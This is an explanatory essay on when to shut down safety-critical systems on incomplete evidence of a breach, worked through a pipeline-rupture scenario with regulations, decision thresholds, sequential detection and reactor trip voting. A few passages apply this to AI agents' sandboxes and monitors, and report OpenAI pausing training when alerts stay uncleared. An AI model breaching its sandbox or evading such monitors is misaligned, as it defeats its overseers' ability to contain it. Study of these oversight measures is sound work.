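# When to shut down a safety-critical system on incomplete evidence of a boundary breach

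## What a shutdown trigger is and what it has to decide

A shutdown trigger is a rule, written in advance, that requires an operator to stop a safety-critical system when certain evidence appears. A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill people or do great damage. Pipelines, nuclear reactors and chemical plants run under such rules. Each depends on a boundary holding, such as a pipe wall or a reactor's pressure limit. For an AI agent, the equivalent is the sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which it works. Triggers matter most when there are signs but no proof that the boundary has been breached, because waiting for proof may let a disaster grow, while stopping at every sign would often mean shutting down unnecessarily.

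Suppose a company moves natural gas through a high-pressure pipeline. At two o'clock on a January morning, the pressure on one forty-mile stretch starts to fall, and by 2:12, when an alarm sounds in the control room, it has dropped from 800 to 700 pounds per square inch. The pipe may have ruptured, or the power station at the far end may have started its turbines early and begun drawing gas heavily, which also lowers the pressure but does no harm. Nobody at the power station answers the phone, and nobody has reported a fire or a smell of gas. The controller can close remotely operated valves at both ends of the stretch. That would stop more gas from reaching a leak, but it would also cut off heat to a town and its hospital.

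### Boundaries, breaches and what the controller does not know

The pipe wall in this case is a safety boundary, meaning a physical barrier or operating limit that the system's safety case (the documented argument that it is safe to run) assumes is intact. The term covers both because engineers often set the limit to protect the barrier. *Technical specifications*, the rule on nuclear plant operating limits in the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines a reactor's "safety limits" as limits on process variables that protect the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. In an example from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training text, the safety analysis used a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so that pressure is the limit. A reactor at 1,330 may have nothing broken, but the safety analysis no longer covers it.

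A breach is any crossing or loss of a safety boundary, whether or not harm has followed. Its extent includes its size, what it has reached and whether it is still growing. A shutdown puts the system into a safe state, which the designers assume is less dangerous than running. In the pipeline's safe state, the valves at both ends are closed.

The controller can make two kinds of error. It can close the valves on a sound pipe, which is a needless shutdown, or keep gas flowing through a ruptured one, which is a missed breach. Engineers call a needless shutdown by automatic equipment a spurious trip. The 2003 edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for protective systems in the process industries (IEC 2003) lists that term as another name for a "safe failure". "Safe" here means only that the fault does not leave the protective equipment in a hazardous state or unable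 to act. The shutdown itself can still hurt people, for example by leaving a hospital without heating in January.

At 2:12 the controller does not know whether the pipe has ruptured, how far any rupture has gone, or whether closing the valves would make anyone safer. These three questions are easy to confuse, but they call for different evidence. The pressure chart mainly helps show whether there is a breach, while learning its extent may take a crew on the ground. If a breach grows while the system runs, not knowing its extent is a poor reason to delay shutdown, though an operator who is certain of the breach will be tempted to wait until the extent is clear.

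Doubt about whether stopping helps is rarer, but some regulations provide for it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a reactor operator who exceeds a safety limit must shut the reactor down, with no exception in the text. The operator of a fuel reprocessing plant must take the specified corrective action or shut down the affected process "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety". Another provision of the Code, on technical safety requirements for nuclear facilities, has a similar exception for a shutdown that would increase the risk to health and safety. Where these exceptions apply, someone has to judge at the time whether shutting down would make things worse. Stopping a process also does not always make it safe. According to a note to the IEC's definition of a safe state, a process may have to pass through several intermediate states before it reaches the final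 one, and sometimes it stays safe only while it is under continuous control.

### The six parts of a trigger

The rule is written beforehand even though the controller on the night will know more than its writers did. Hayes (2012), in *Use of safety barriers in operational safety decision making*, gives the usual reason, which is that preset limits often spare staff from having to weigh safety against production in the moment. At 2:12 that weighing would be lopsided, because the loss from closing the valves is certain and immediate, while the rupture is only a possibility.

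A complete trigger has six parts. The pipeline company might write them like this:

| Part | What it settles | The invented pipeline's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Which observation sets the rule in motion | An unexpected pressure loss of more than 10 percent within 15 minutes, or a report of fire or escaping gas |
| Evidential standard | How sure the decision-maker must be, and of what | Sure that there is no rupture, on the strength of two independent sources that account for the drop |
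| Diagnosis time limit | How long staff may look for a harmless explanation | 30 minutes from the signal |
| Default | What happens if the question is still open at that point | The valves close |
| Authority to stop | Who may stop the system, and must | The controller on duty, without asking a manager |
| Restart condition | What someone must show, and to whom, before the gas flows again | A crew has inspected and tested the line, and a safety manager with no responsibility for deliveries has agreed |

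The signal in the table resembles one in US law and uses the same figures. Under *Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards* (2022), issued by the US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), a pressure loss of more than 10 percent within 15 minutes is one of the signs that count as a "notification of potential rupture". Operators may document a different threshold where changes in demand make larger swings normal. The 10 percent threshold is sensitive, since pressure fell much further in ruptures that PHMSA had investigated, from about 850 pounds per square inch to about 100 in one line and from 1,160 to zero in another. The loss must also be "unanticipated or unexplained", so a drop that nobody expected still counts after someone in the control room has thought of an explanation for it.

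The evidential standard sets how sure the controller must be, and whether it must be sure that the pipe has ruptured or that it has not. People tend to argue only about how sure it must be. That depends on how bad it would be to shut down when the pipe is intact or to keep running when it has ruptured, and a short formula can express the relationship.

A time limit does little unless the rules also specify what to do when it expires. If the manual gives the controller 30 minutes to find the cause but no instruction for what to do after that, the controller will probably keep looking. One reactor specification published by the NRC sets a default. When the plant cannot meet a condition for operation, in circumstances that the specification does not otherwise address, the operator must bring it to hot shutdown (the nuclear reaction stopped, the coolant still hot) within eight hours and to cold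 shutdown within the next 30 hours, unless corrective measures permit it to keep running. The time allowed for continued operation is counted "from initial discovery". The plant must shut down unless the problem is fixed, so nobody has to make a new decision to stop.

A trigger can easily leave unclear who has the authority to shut the system down. If the controller has to wake a manager, who wants to consult a director, they will spend the half hour on phone calls. The US rule for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), requires employers to write down the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and to assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. They must also have a written procedure for starting up afterwards, but the rule doesn't require them to ask anyone outside the plant. Nuclear reactors are regulated more strictly,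 and only the regulator can authorise a plant to resume after it has exceeded a safety limit. Restart conditions also affect the decision to stop, because the harder it is to restart, the more disruptive a needless shutdown is, and the more reluctant the controller will be to shut down at 2:42.

### "When confirmed" and "unless ruled out"

Much of the disagreement about shutdown rules is over which of two wordings to use. The rule in one company's manual is "stop when a breach is confirmed", while the rule in another's is "stop unless a breach is ruled out within 30 minutes".

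The two wordings lead to different decisions on the January night. By 2:42 the controller has called the power station four times without an answer. The pressure has levelled off at 690, which would fit a steady draw by the turbines but might also fit a partial rupture. A crew is still half an hour's drive from the line. This evidence neither confirms a rupture nor rules one out, so a controller working under the "confirmed" wording keeps the gas flowing and one working under the "ruled out" wording closes the valves, even though they may agree on how likely a rupture is.

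The two wordings lead to different actions only while the evidence is unresolved. If the power station had answered at 2:20 and its meters had matched the drop, both controllers would have carried on. If a police officer had reported a burning crater, both would have stopped. But the wordings also give a company different incentives to diagnose problems quickly. Under "confirmed", deliveries continue for as long as the investigation does. Under "ruled out", each extra minute of investigation brings a shutdown closer, so a company that wants to avoid needless shutdowns has a motive to buy better instruments and make sure somebody at the power station answers the phone. The deadline also creates a risk that staff will talk themselves into an innocent explanation at minute 29, which the requirement for two independent sources is meant to make harder.

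PHMSA and the pipeline industry disagreed publicly about when operators should have to treat warning signs as a rupture. In its 2020 proposal, the agency treated the warning signs as a rupture, gave operators 40 minutes from the first report or observation to isolate the pipe, and asked for comments on a 10-minute limit for identifying a rupture. The American Petroleum Institute and the Association of Oil Pipe Lines wanted a rupture to count as identified only once the operator had enough information to reasonably determine that it had occurred. They warned that a 10-minute limit would push operators of remote lines to treat doubtful events as ruptures. Gas pipeline companies objected to rushing a decision that could cut off customers. One of them, Northern Natural Gas, cited prolonged loss of heat in homes and interrupted power generation.

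The industry largely got its way. In the final rule, the warning signs became a "notification of potential rupture". When operators receive one, they must call the emergency services and start finding out whether the rupture is real. The deadline for closing the valves, now 30 minutes, starts only when the operator identifies a rupture under its own written procedures. Operators must do this "as soon as practicable", but the rule sets no fixed time limit for it. The National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024) describes the 30 minutes as a performance metric for isolating a rupture, which seems right because the limit doesn't cover the time spent deciding whether there is one.

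PHMSA had misgivings about this. It thought 10 minutes was achievable with existing technology, though hard to impose on every kind of line. It considered starting the valve deadline at notification but decided against it to avoid delaying a rule that had already taken a decade, and it warned that long delays in identifying ruptures could happen again. The industry's worry about needless winter shutdowns deserves weight, but it mostly supports a longer limit. Northern Natural Gas itself suggested allowing 60 minutes in total to identify a rupture and close the valves, which would at least have capped the whole interval.

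OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has since chosen the "ruled out" wording for some of its own work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must immediately pause the training run or evaluation if they cannot determine within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* says the teams are "expected to pause", which would be a weaker default.

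### Measuring the shutdown gap

The shutdown gap is the time between when a rule required shutdown and when the system stopped. To measure it, an investigator needs to know when the signal reached the operator, what the rule then allowed, and when the system stopped.

Suppose that on the January night a sheriff's deputy reports a fire beside the line at 3:10, and the controller accepts that the pipe has ruptured. The valves are fully shut at 3:20. Under the "ruled out" wording, shutdown was due at 2:42, so the gap is 38 minutes. Under "confirmed", it was due at 3:10, so the gap is 10 minutes. If the company's rule also allowed 30 minutes after confirmation to close the valves, there is no gap. Gas escaped for 80 minutes whichever rule applied. The starting point matters as much in real cases. By PHMSA's account of the 2010 pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, the operator isolated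 the pipe 95 minutes after the rupture but only 21 minutes after confirming it.

For this reason a gap means little unless the full time from signal to stop is given with it. That time should start when the signal first arrives anywhere in the organisation. The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Notification of Potential Rupture*, which reproduces the federal wording for liquid pipelines, likewise treats notice to the operator, or observation by it, as enough, whether the source is a controller, field staff or a member of the public. The time should end when the valves are fully closed, since gas keeps flowing after someone has decided to close them.

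Strictly speaking, a long delay is a shutdown gap only if somebody broke a rule. Suppose the pipeline is the hospital's only source of heat, and the company got permission the previous summer to leave the valves open in an emergency. A controller who leaves them open is using an authorised exception, so the gap is zero however long the gas flows. PHMSA allows such exceptions for gas lines only if the operator shows in advance that closing the valve would be detrimental to public safety, has the agreement of local emergency responders, and has written procedures for the decision. The agency refused to let operators and responders make the arrangement during an incident, because the discussion could delay isolating the pipe. Permission improvised at 2:50 therefore does not qualify, and the minutes after it count towards the gap.

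The remaining possibility is that the company had no rule. Its manual tells controllers to investigate abnormal pressures and leaves the rest to them. Running until 3:20 may then have been a terrible decision, but no rule set a time for shutdown, so there is no point from which to measure a delay. Staff without a rule may still set their own limit. At a chemical plant, a nuclear power station and an air navigation service provider, Hayes found experienced operating staff drawing their own "line in the sand" when something abnormal happened, based on which safety barriers were still working. Such a line can be a good one, but unless someone writes it down before the event, an investigator will struggle to show later where it was or whether it moved during the night. Having no rule can also be illegal. A US chemical plant covered by the Code of Federal Regulations breaks the law if it has never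 written down its conditions for emergency shutdown, even if nothing goes wrong.

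## How much evidence should be enough to stop

If a missed breach would do much more harm than a needless shutdown, a small probability of a breach is enough to justify shutting the system down.

### The break-even probability

Let C be the cost of a needless shutdown, L the harm that stopping would avoid if the breach is real, and p the probability of a breach. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the shutdown is needless only if there is no breach. Running on has an expected cost of p × L. The two are equal when p is C/(C + L), so the operator should stop when

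p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that closing the valves on a sound pipe costs the gas company and its customers 50 units, and that a missed rupture does 2,500 units of avoidable harm. The controller should then close the valves if the probability of a rupture is above 50/2,550, or about 2 percent. Even a controller who is 97 percent sure that the pipe is intact should close them, because the remaining 3 percent chance of a rupture is above that threshold.

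L includes only harm that a shutdown can still prevent. If half the damage is already done, L falls to 1,250 and the threshold rises to almost 4 percent. L also has to be the average harm across everything that counts as a breach. Combining the probability of any breach with the harm from the worst one gives a threshold that is too low.

The formula is well known in medicine, where it is used to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. B corresponds to L, and H to C.

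Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, apply a similar rule to evacuations around Mount Vesuvius. They count the cost of evacuating whether or not the volcano erupts, which makes the threshold C/L. (With the pipeline's figures, that is 2.00 percent instead of 1.96.) They put the economic loss from a three-month evacuation at about 8,000 euros a person and the value of saving a life at 800,000 euros, and assume that evacuating would save the life of one resident in ten. The threshold is then 8,000 divided by a tenth of 800,000, or 10 percent. A scientist would call a 10 percent chance of eruption low confidence, and Marzocchi and Woo note that some volcanologists in simulation exercises near Naples and Auckland preferred to wait until the probability was reasonably high. Waiting may be best for a scientist who fears blame for a false alarm, but it is worse for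 residents once the probability has passed the threshold.

### Why a probably false alarm can be enough

When an alarm goes off, the controller has to work out the probability of a breach from how often breaches happen and how reliable the alarm is. This is done with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose one shift in 1,000 has a breach, and the alarm sounds in 90 percent of shifts with a breach and 1 percent of shifts without one. In 100,000 shifts, the alarm would sound in 90 of the 100 shifts with a breach and 999 of the 99,900 without one. Of these 1,089 alarms, 90 are real, so the probability of a breach after an alarm is about 8 percent.

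Stopping is right even though the alarm is probably false, because the 8 percent chance of a real breach is well above the 2 percent threshold. For every real breach there will be about 11 needless shutdowns, which together cost about 555 units, while missing the breach would cost 2,500. Earthquake warnings pose a similar choice. According to *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy* (2019), users who can tolerate false alerts do best overall if they ask for warnings of shaking much weaker than the level that causes damage. They get many false alerts but miss few damaging earthquakes.

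With such a record, staff will see about 11 false alarms for each real one and may stop believing any of them. The ratio gets worse as breaches become rarer, and monitors of AI agents have the same problem. A company can reduce the problem by buying a better alarm or by checking each alarm before shutting the system down.

### How long a check may take

Checking takes time, during which a real breach does harm. Suppose the harm grows by 5 units a minute, so the 2,500 units correspond to a rupture that runs for a little over eight hours before anyone finds it. A check, such as reaching the power station and comparing its meters, would clear 80 percent of false alarms and would never clear a real breach. If the check doesn't clear the alarm, the controller closes the valves.

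The check helps only when the alarm is false, which has a probability of about 92 percent. In that case it avoids a needless shutdown four times out of five, so it reduces the expected loss by 0.92 × 0.8 × 50, or about 37 units. Each minute of waiting adds 5 units of loss if the breach is real, or about 0.41 units in expectation. The expected loss from waiting therefore equals the reduction after about 89 minutes. The controller should wait for the check if it takes less time than that, and otherwise stop at once.

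A company can therefore calculate the maximum time to spend on diagnosis, which is 89 minutes here. A check that takes nearly that long gains very little. A 30-minute check beats an immediate shutdown by about 24 units, but an 85-minute check beats it by less than two. The limit also changes considerably with the assumptions.

| What changes | Longest check worth waiting for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89 minutes |
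| Harm accrues at 10 units a minute | 44 minutes |
| The check clears 40 percent of false alarms | 44 minutes |
| A first check has failed to clear the alarm, and staff want a second, independent one | 18 minutes |
| The check wrongly clears one real breach in 20 | 67 minutes |
| The check wrongly clears one real breach in five | None |

A time limit should not restart with each new idea about what the problem might be. When a good check fails to clear the alarm, the probability of a breach rises from 8 to 31 percent (fourth row), so there is less reason to wait for another check. The last two rows show how harmful false reassurance is. If staff under pressure accept a convenient explanation for one real breach in five, the company would do better to skip the check, however quick it is.

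*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaces the single threshold with two. A doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test first in between. For a 30-minute check on the pipeline, the thresholds are about 0.4 percent and 21 percent. An alarm that leaves an 8 percent chance of a breach falls between them, so the controller should check before deciding whether to shut down. A report of fire beside the line would push the probability far above 21 percent, so the controller should shut down without checking further.

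Marzocchi and Woo ask the same question about a volcano, where the authorities must choose between evacuating now and waiting for the next scientific bulletin. Their answer depends on how many people would lose the chance to get out because of the wait. With a threshold of 10 percent and a threat as likely to rise as to fall, the authorities should evacuate at once if waiting would leave more than another 10 percent of the population behind. Marzocchi and Woo think a delay of a day or two might well leave that many behind around Naples, where traffic could block the roads. So the time limit depends partly on how long the protective action takes. If a valve takes 20 minutes to close, operators have 20 fewer minutes to decide.

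### Adding up weak signals

Often the evidence is not a single alarm, as in the cases so far, but a series of small oddities, none of which would justify a shutdown on its own. Suppose the control room gets a pressure reading every minute, and a sound pipe gives a slightly low reading 20 percent of the time, while a leaking one does so 40 percent of the time. One low reading then doubles the odds of a leak. If they started at one in 1,000, they are now about two in 1,000, and the controller is right to keep the pipe running.

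If the controller judges each new low reading alone, the probability will be two in 1,000 every time. But five low readings in a row multiply the odds by 32 and bring the probability to about 3 percent, which is above the threshold. The controller had a good reason to dismiss each reading but ignored the evidence they provide together.

The remedy, which statisticians call sequential detection, is to keep a running score. In this example, each low reading adds 7 points, and each normal reading, which is evidence against a leak, subtracts 3. The points are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the odds. A score of 30 means the evidence has multiplied the odds of a leak by about 20, enough to raise them from one in 1,000 to the 2 percent threshold. Five low readings out of six score 32, which is just above that threshold.

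Abraham Wald used such a score in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After every observation, Wald's test either accepts the harmless explanation, rejects it or continues to another observation. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The English doctor Harold Shipman murdered patients over many years, and each death could pass as natural. According to the reference article *Sequential probability ratio test*, Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that running Wald's test on the deaths could have helped identify him well before anyone did.

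Wald's test assumes that the pipe was either sound or leaking from the first reading. A controller usually monitors a pipe that was sound at first but may have started to leak at any time since. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, handles this by never letting the score fall below zero. Otherwise months of normal readings would build up a large negative score, which evidence of a new leak would have to cancel before anyone noticed the leak.

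In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) show how small a change a CUSUM chart can detect. They simulated random readings with an average of zero, then raised the average by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings. The change is invisible in a plot of the readings, but a CUSUM chart with its alarm level set at 2 detected it 60 readings after it occurred. With the level at 1, the chart would have reacted faster but would also have given a false alarm at reading 112.

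Every detector trades false alarms against delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how a "trigger-happy" detector stops the process before anything has changed, while one that tries too hard to avoid false alarms reacts late. As the alarm level rises, the average time between false alarms grows exponentially, but the delay grows only in proportion to the level. *Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022) uses the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads shifts from 20 to 25 percent. For that coin, doubling the average time between false alarms adds only about 94 tosses to the delay. Waiting for 94 more readings may be acceptable with a slow leak, but a rupture could empty the line in that time.

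The older practice of judging each reading alone is useful for sudden, large changes. Xie and colleagues note that it gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, but that it suffers "information loss" when the aim is to balance delay against false alarms, especially if the change is small. A company can set one trigger for a single extreme reading and another for the accumulated score. The score is valid only if the readings provide separate evidence. Five low readings from one faulty gauge are one piece of evidence, and automatic systems that use sensor voting need sensors that fail independently for the same reason.

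Unlike the CUSUM score, a method devised by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev gives the probability of a breach. It updates that probability after each reading, allowing for the chance that a breach has just begun, and signals a stop when the probability passes a fixed level. If its assumptions hold, it gives the shortest average delay in detecting a breach for any given probability of a false alarm. But it requires an estimate of how often breaches begin, and a new kind of system may have no record to base one on.

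### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

The precautionary principle is a family of rules, mostly from environmental policy, for acting without reliable probabilities. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts, the 1992 Rio Declaration told governments not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, which scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

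*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarises Neil Manson's 2002 argument that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. A damage condition names the harm, a knowledge condition states how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and that harm, and a remedy says what to do. A shutdown trigger fits this pattern. For the pipeline, the damage is an explosion or fire, the knowledge condition is that nobody has ruled out a rupture within 30 minutes, and the remedy is to close the valves. The controller can apply this trigger without estimating a probability.

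Most of the difficulty lies in the knowledge condition. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough, the principle defeats itself because, as Manson objected, the precaution could always lead to a catastrophe too. But Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence the condition demands, the less the principle applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for, which is the problem with a rule to stop only "when confirmed".

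Some philosophers have tried to avoid relying on likelihoods by using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of shutting the pipeline is a loss of 50 units and the worst outcome of running it is a loss of 2,500, so maximin would require closing the valves even with no alarm. Gardiner, who defends the rule, limits it to cases where likelihoods are unknown or very insecure, the threats are realistic, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum. Ordinary operation fails the last condition because a town in January cares a great deal about its gas supply.

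In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) makes the best-known objection to strong versions of the principle, which is that they lead "in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. Sunstein says people believe the principle guides them because they are looking at only some of the risks. A pipeline controller who thought only about explosions would make that mistake, since cutting off heat can kill people too.

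Defenders reply that this objection caricatures the principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall says that Sunstein attacks a rule that any risk can trigger, however small, and assumes that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe harm, and in many historical cases, such as asbestos, the risks were far from equal. Steel adds a consistency test, under which a version of the principle must not recommend against its own remedy. If there is equally strong evidence that closing the valves could do the same kind of damage, the rule is badly written and needs a higher bar or a different remedy.

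These replies seem to defend the principle successfully, but even if we accept them, someone still has to compare the harms on both sides, which is Sunstein's practical point. The threshold formula can include that comparison. If losing heat in the hospital raises the harm of a needless shutdown from 50 to 1,000 units, the threshold rises from 2 percent to about 29 percent, and the 8 percent alarm is no longer enough to justify a shutdown. Installing a backup boiler would lower the threshold again. Marzocchi and Woo similarly observe that giving evacuees food or a living allowance reduces the cost of leaving and so justifies calling an evacuation earlier.

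### Unknown costs, other people's costs and convenient numbers

Nobody knows C and L exactly. Medicine has had the formula since the 1970s, but *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* finds no consensus on how best to set the threshold, which depends on how individual doctors and patients weigh the risks and benefits. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the model is not widely used in practice because its answers have seemed implausibly far from what doctors do. The mismatch could be due to a flaw in the model or in the doctors' decisions.

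Rough estimates can still be enough to decide many cases, because only the ratio of L to C matters. If the harm from a missed breach is between 1,000 and 10,000 units, the threshold is between about 5 and 0.5 percent, so an alarm that indicates an 8 percent probability of a breach justifies a shutdown across that whole range. The formula helps least when the probability falls inside the range of plausible thresholds. The company then has to choose a default, and it could use a precautionary rule to do so.

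A harder problem is that the person who decides may bear only part of the harm from a missed breach. Suppose the pipeline company pays the full 50 units for a needless shutdown but, because of insurance and bankruptcy law, bears only a tenth of the harm from a missed breach. Its own threshold is then 50/300, or about 17 percent, so it will keep operating after an alarm that implies an 8 percent chance of a breach, even if its managers calculate correctly. Controllers who expect a reprimand for every needless shutdown will have a higher threshold still. Even a calculation that includes everyone's losses gives a loss to shareholders the same weight as an equal loss to a family living beside the pipe, who gain little from keeping it running and never agreed to the risk. A regulator who thinks this difference matters has to give the family's losses extra weight or set a lower threshold directly.

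The numbers are also easy to manipulate. In the alarm example, changing a single figure by a factor of about 4.5 reverses the decision. A manager who wants to keep running can argue that a missed breach would do 550 units of harm instead of 2,500, that breaches happen once in 4,500 shifts instead of once in 1,000, or that the alarm gives false readings 4.5 percent of the time. Each of these claims can sound reasonable to someone tired on a night shift. Changing all three figures by a factor of 1.7 each also reverses the decision, and is harder to spot.

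Honest estimates can be just as uncertain. Marzocchi and Woo derived their value for a life from an Italian offer of 30,000 euros to each family willing to leave the danger zone around Vesuvius. They divided it by an assumed family size of 3.5 and then by a 1 percent chance of dying in an eruption, a figure based on three large eruptions in 2,000 years. They describe it as only indicative. They recommend settling the rules well before a crisis, with a record that a later inquiry can follow, so that people argue over the figures before anyone knows which answer would be convenient.

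A precautionary rule avoids the arithmetic, but interested parties can manipulate it too. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who invoked precaution against American competitors more likely to grow genetically modified crops. The words "ruled out" in a shutdown rule can be abused in the same way, which is why the pipeline rule requires two independent sources.

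## Automatic shutdown: sensors, voting and false trips

An automatic trip stops a system without waiting for anyone to decide. Engineers choose in advance what to measure, what value triggers a shutdown and which circuit carries it out. The equipment can still miss a breach or shut down a system whose boundary is intact, and reducing one error often increases the other.

### Set points and fail-safe circuits

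The set point is the value at which the equipment trips, and engineers place it short of the limit it protects. According to guidance from ISA (2000), an engineering society for instrumentation, the trip should end a dangerous excursion before the process reaches its safety limit, and the set point must allow for instrument error. For the reactor whose safety analysis used a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the set point could be no higher than 1,290 if the gauges could read 15 pounds low and the pressure could rise another 20 pounds before the shutdown took effect. A wider margin would protect the limit better, but harmless swings would trip the reactor more often because the set point would be closer to normal operating pressure.

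The circuit also has to handle evidence that goes missing because a cable is cut or a power supply fails. The usual solution is to let the system run only while a healthy signal keeps arriving. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of two events at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey, describes such a design. Electric power held up the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they drop into the core. The power ran through two circuit breakers in series. Each breaker opened when its coil lost voltage, and the rods fell if either breaker opened. The hardware therefore applied the "unless ruled out" wording and allowed no time for diagnosis.

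Fail-safe design protects against a lost signal but not against a wrong one. A pressure gauge stuck at a normal reading will keep indicating normal pressure during a rupture, and a breaker with a jammed latch stays closed even after its coil loses voltage. Designers therefore install several channels, each with its own sensor and wiring, and a rule for combining their votes.

### Voting

Suppose each channel has a 1 percent chance of failing to trip during a shift with a breach, and a 1 percent chance of tripping falsely during a shift without one. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can stop the system. It misses a breach only if both channels fail, and the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. But a false signal from either channel stops the system, so the chance of a false trip almost doubles, to 1.99 percent. In a two-out-of-two arrangement, both channels must agree,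 so the chance of a missed breach is 1.99 percent and the chance of a false trip is 0.01 percent.

In two-out-of-three voting, any two channels together can stop the system. It misses a breach only if at least two channels fail, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. The same arithmetic applies to needless trips. The last column of the table assumes one breach in 1,000 shifts and uses the pipeline's costs of 50 units for a needless shutdown and 2,500 for a missed breach.

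| Arrangement | Missed breach | Needless trip | Expected loss over 1,000 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 525 units |
| One-out-of-two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 994 units |
| Two-out-of-two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 55 units |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 16 units |

One-out-of-two voting misses the fewest breaches but does worst overall, because shifts without a breach far outnumber those with one. It would beat two-out-of-three here only if a missed breach did about 99,000 times as much harm as a needless shutdown. Adding a third channel is usually a cheaper way to protect against both errors.

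### When the channels fail together

These figures hold only if each channel fails independently, and often they don't. One technician may miscalibrate every gauge, or damp may corrode them all. Engineers call this common-cause failure and usually model it with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated beta factors from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. They suggest 15 percent for instruments that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, compared with 6 percent in an earlier industry handbook. Their figures for other equipment range from 11 percent for pressure safety valves to 20 percent for fire dampers, compared with earlier values of 5 to 7 percent. The installations differed widely, and some had no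 common-cause failures in certain types of equipment.

With a beta factor of 15 percent, each channel's 1 percent chance of failure consists of 0.85 percent from its own faults and 0.15 percent from shared ones. The probability that a one-out-of-two system misses a breach is now about 0.0085² + 0.0015, or 0.157 percent. That is nearly 16 times the earlier figure, and shared causes account for about 95 percent of it. Adding a third identical channel, with any one of the three able to stop the system, would only reduce the probability to 0.150 percent. If the channels were independent, the third would reduce it a hundredfold.

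The standard formulas also take account of testing. In the simplified version in Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, a channel's average probability of being out of action, p, is half its rate of hidden dangerous failures multiplied by the time between tests. A channel that fails once in 50 years and has a yearly test therefore has a p of 1 percent. For one-out-of-two, the probability that both are out of action is

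(4/3) × p² + β × p

The factor of 4/3 arises because both channels are most likely to be dead just before a test. With a beta factor of 15 percent, the result is 0.163 percent, again mostly from the common-cause term. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), a guide to calculations used with the safety standard IEC 61508, also covers staggered testing, in which technicians test the channels at different times. This can reveal a shared fault sooner. The simple beta factor treats every shared failure as disabling all the channels, when it might disable only two of three. The method in SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* adds a correction for each voting arrangement.

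Reactor records support the general result. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* covers trip systems at US Westinghouse reactors from 1984 to 1995. It estimates that the automatic equipment in one common design would fail about 2.2 times in 100,000 demands, and that common causes contribute about 95 percent of that. Idaho National Laboratory's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* puts the common-cause share at about 99 percent for another maker's reactors. A backup helps most when it doesn't depend on the parts most likely to fail. Allowing for an operator who trips the reactor by hand cuts the Westinghouse estimate by about three quarters, mainly because the manual signal bypasses a pair of circuit cards that could fail together. In one Combustion Engineering design, the reduction was only 13 percent.

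A common-cause failure can also go unnoticed, as happened at Salem 1. On 22 February 1983, low water in a steam generator set off the trip signal during startup, but both breakers stayed closed. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. Investigators examined why the operators had tripped the reactor and missed the failure of the automatic trip. Three days later both breakers failed again, and this time the operators took 25 seconds. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* describes this as the first time a US commercial reactor had failed to trip automatically on a valid signal.

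The latches had jammed in both breakers, so the fail-safe coils could not open them. NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes the jamming to wear from improper maintenance. The manual trip worked because it also energised a second coil, which opened the breakers by a different mechanism. The NRC later required many plants to connect that second mechanism to the automatic signal. It also required plants to have a programme for analysing every unscheduled shutdown and deciding when a restart would be safe. It had warned the industry about closely related breaker problems in 1977 and 1979.

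### What needless trips cost

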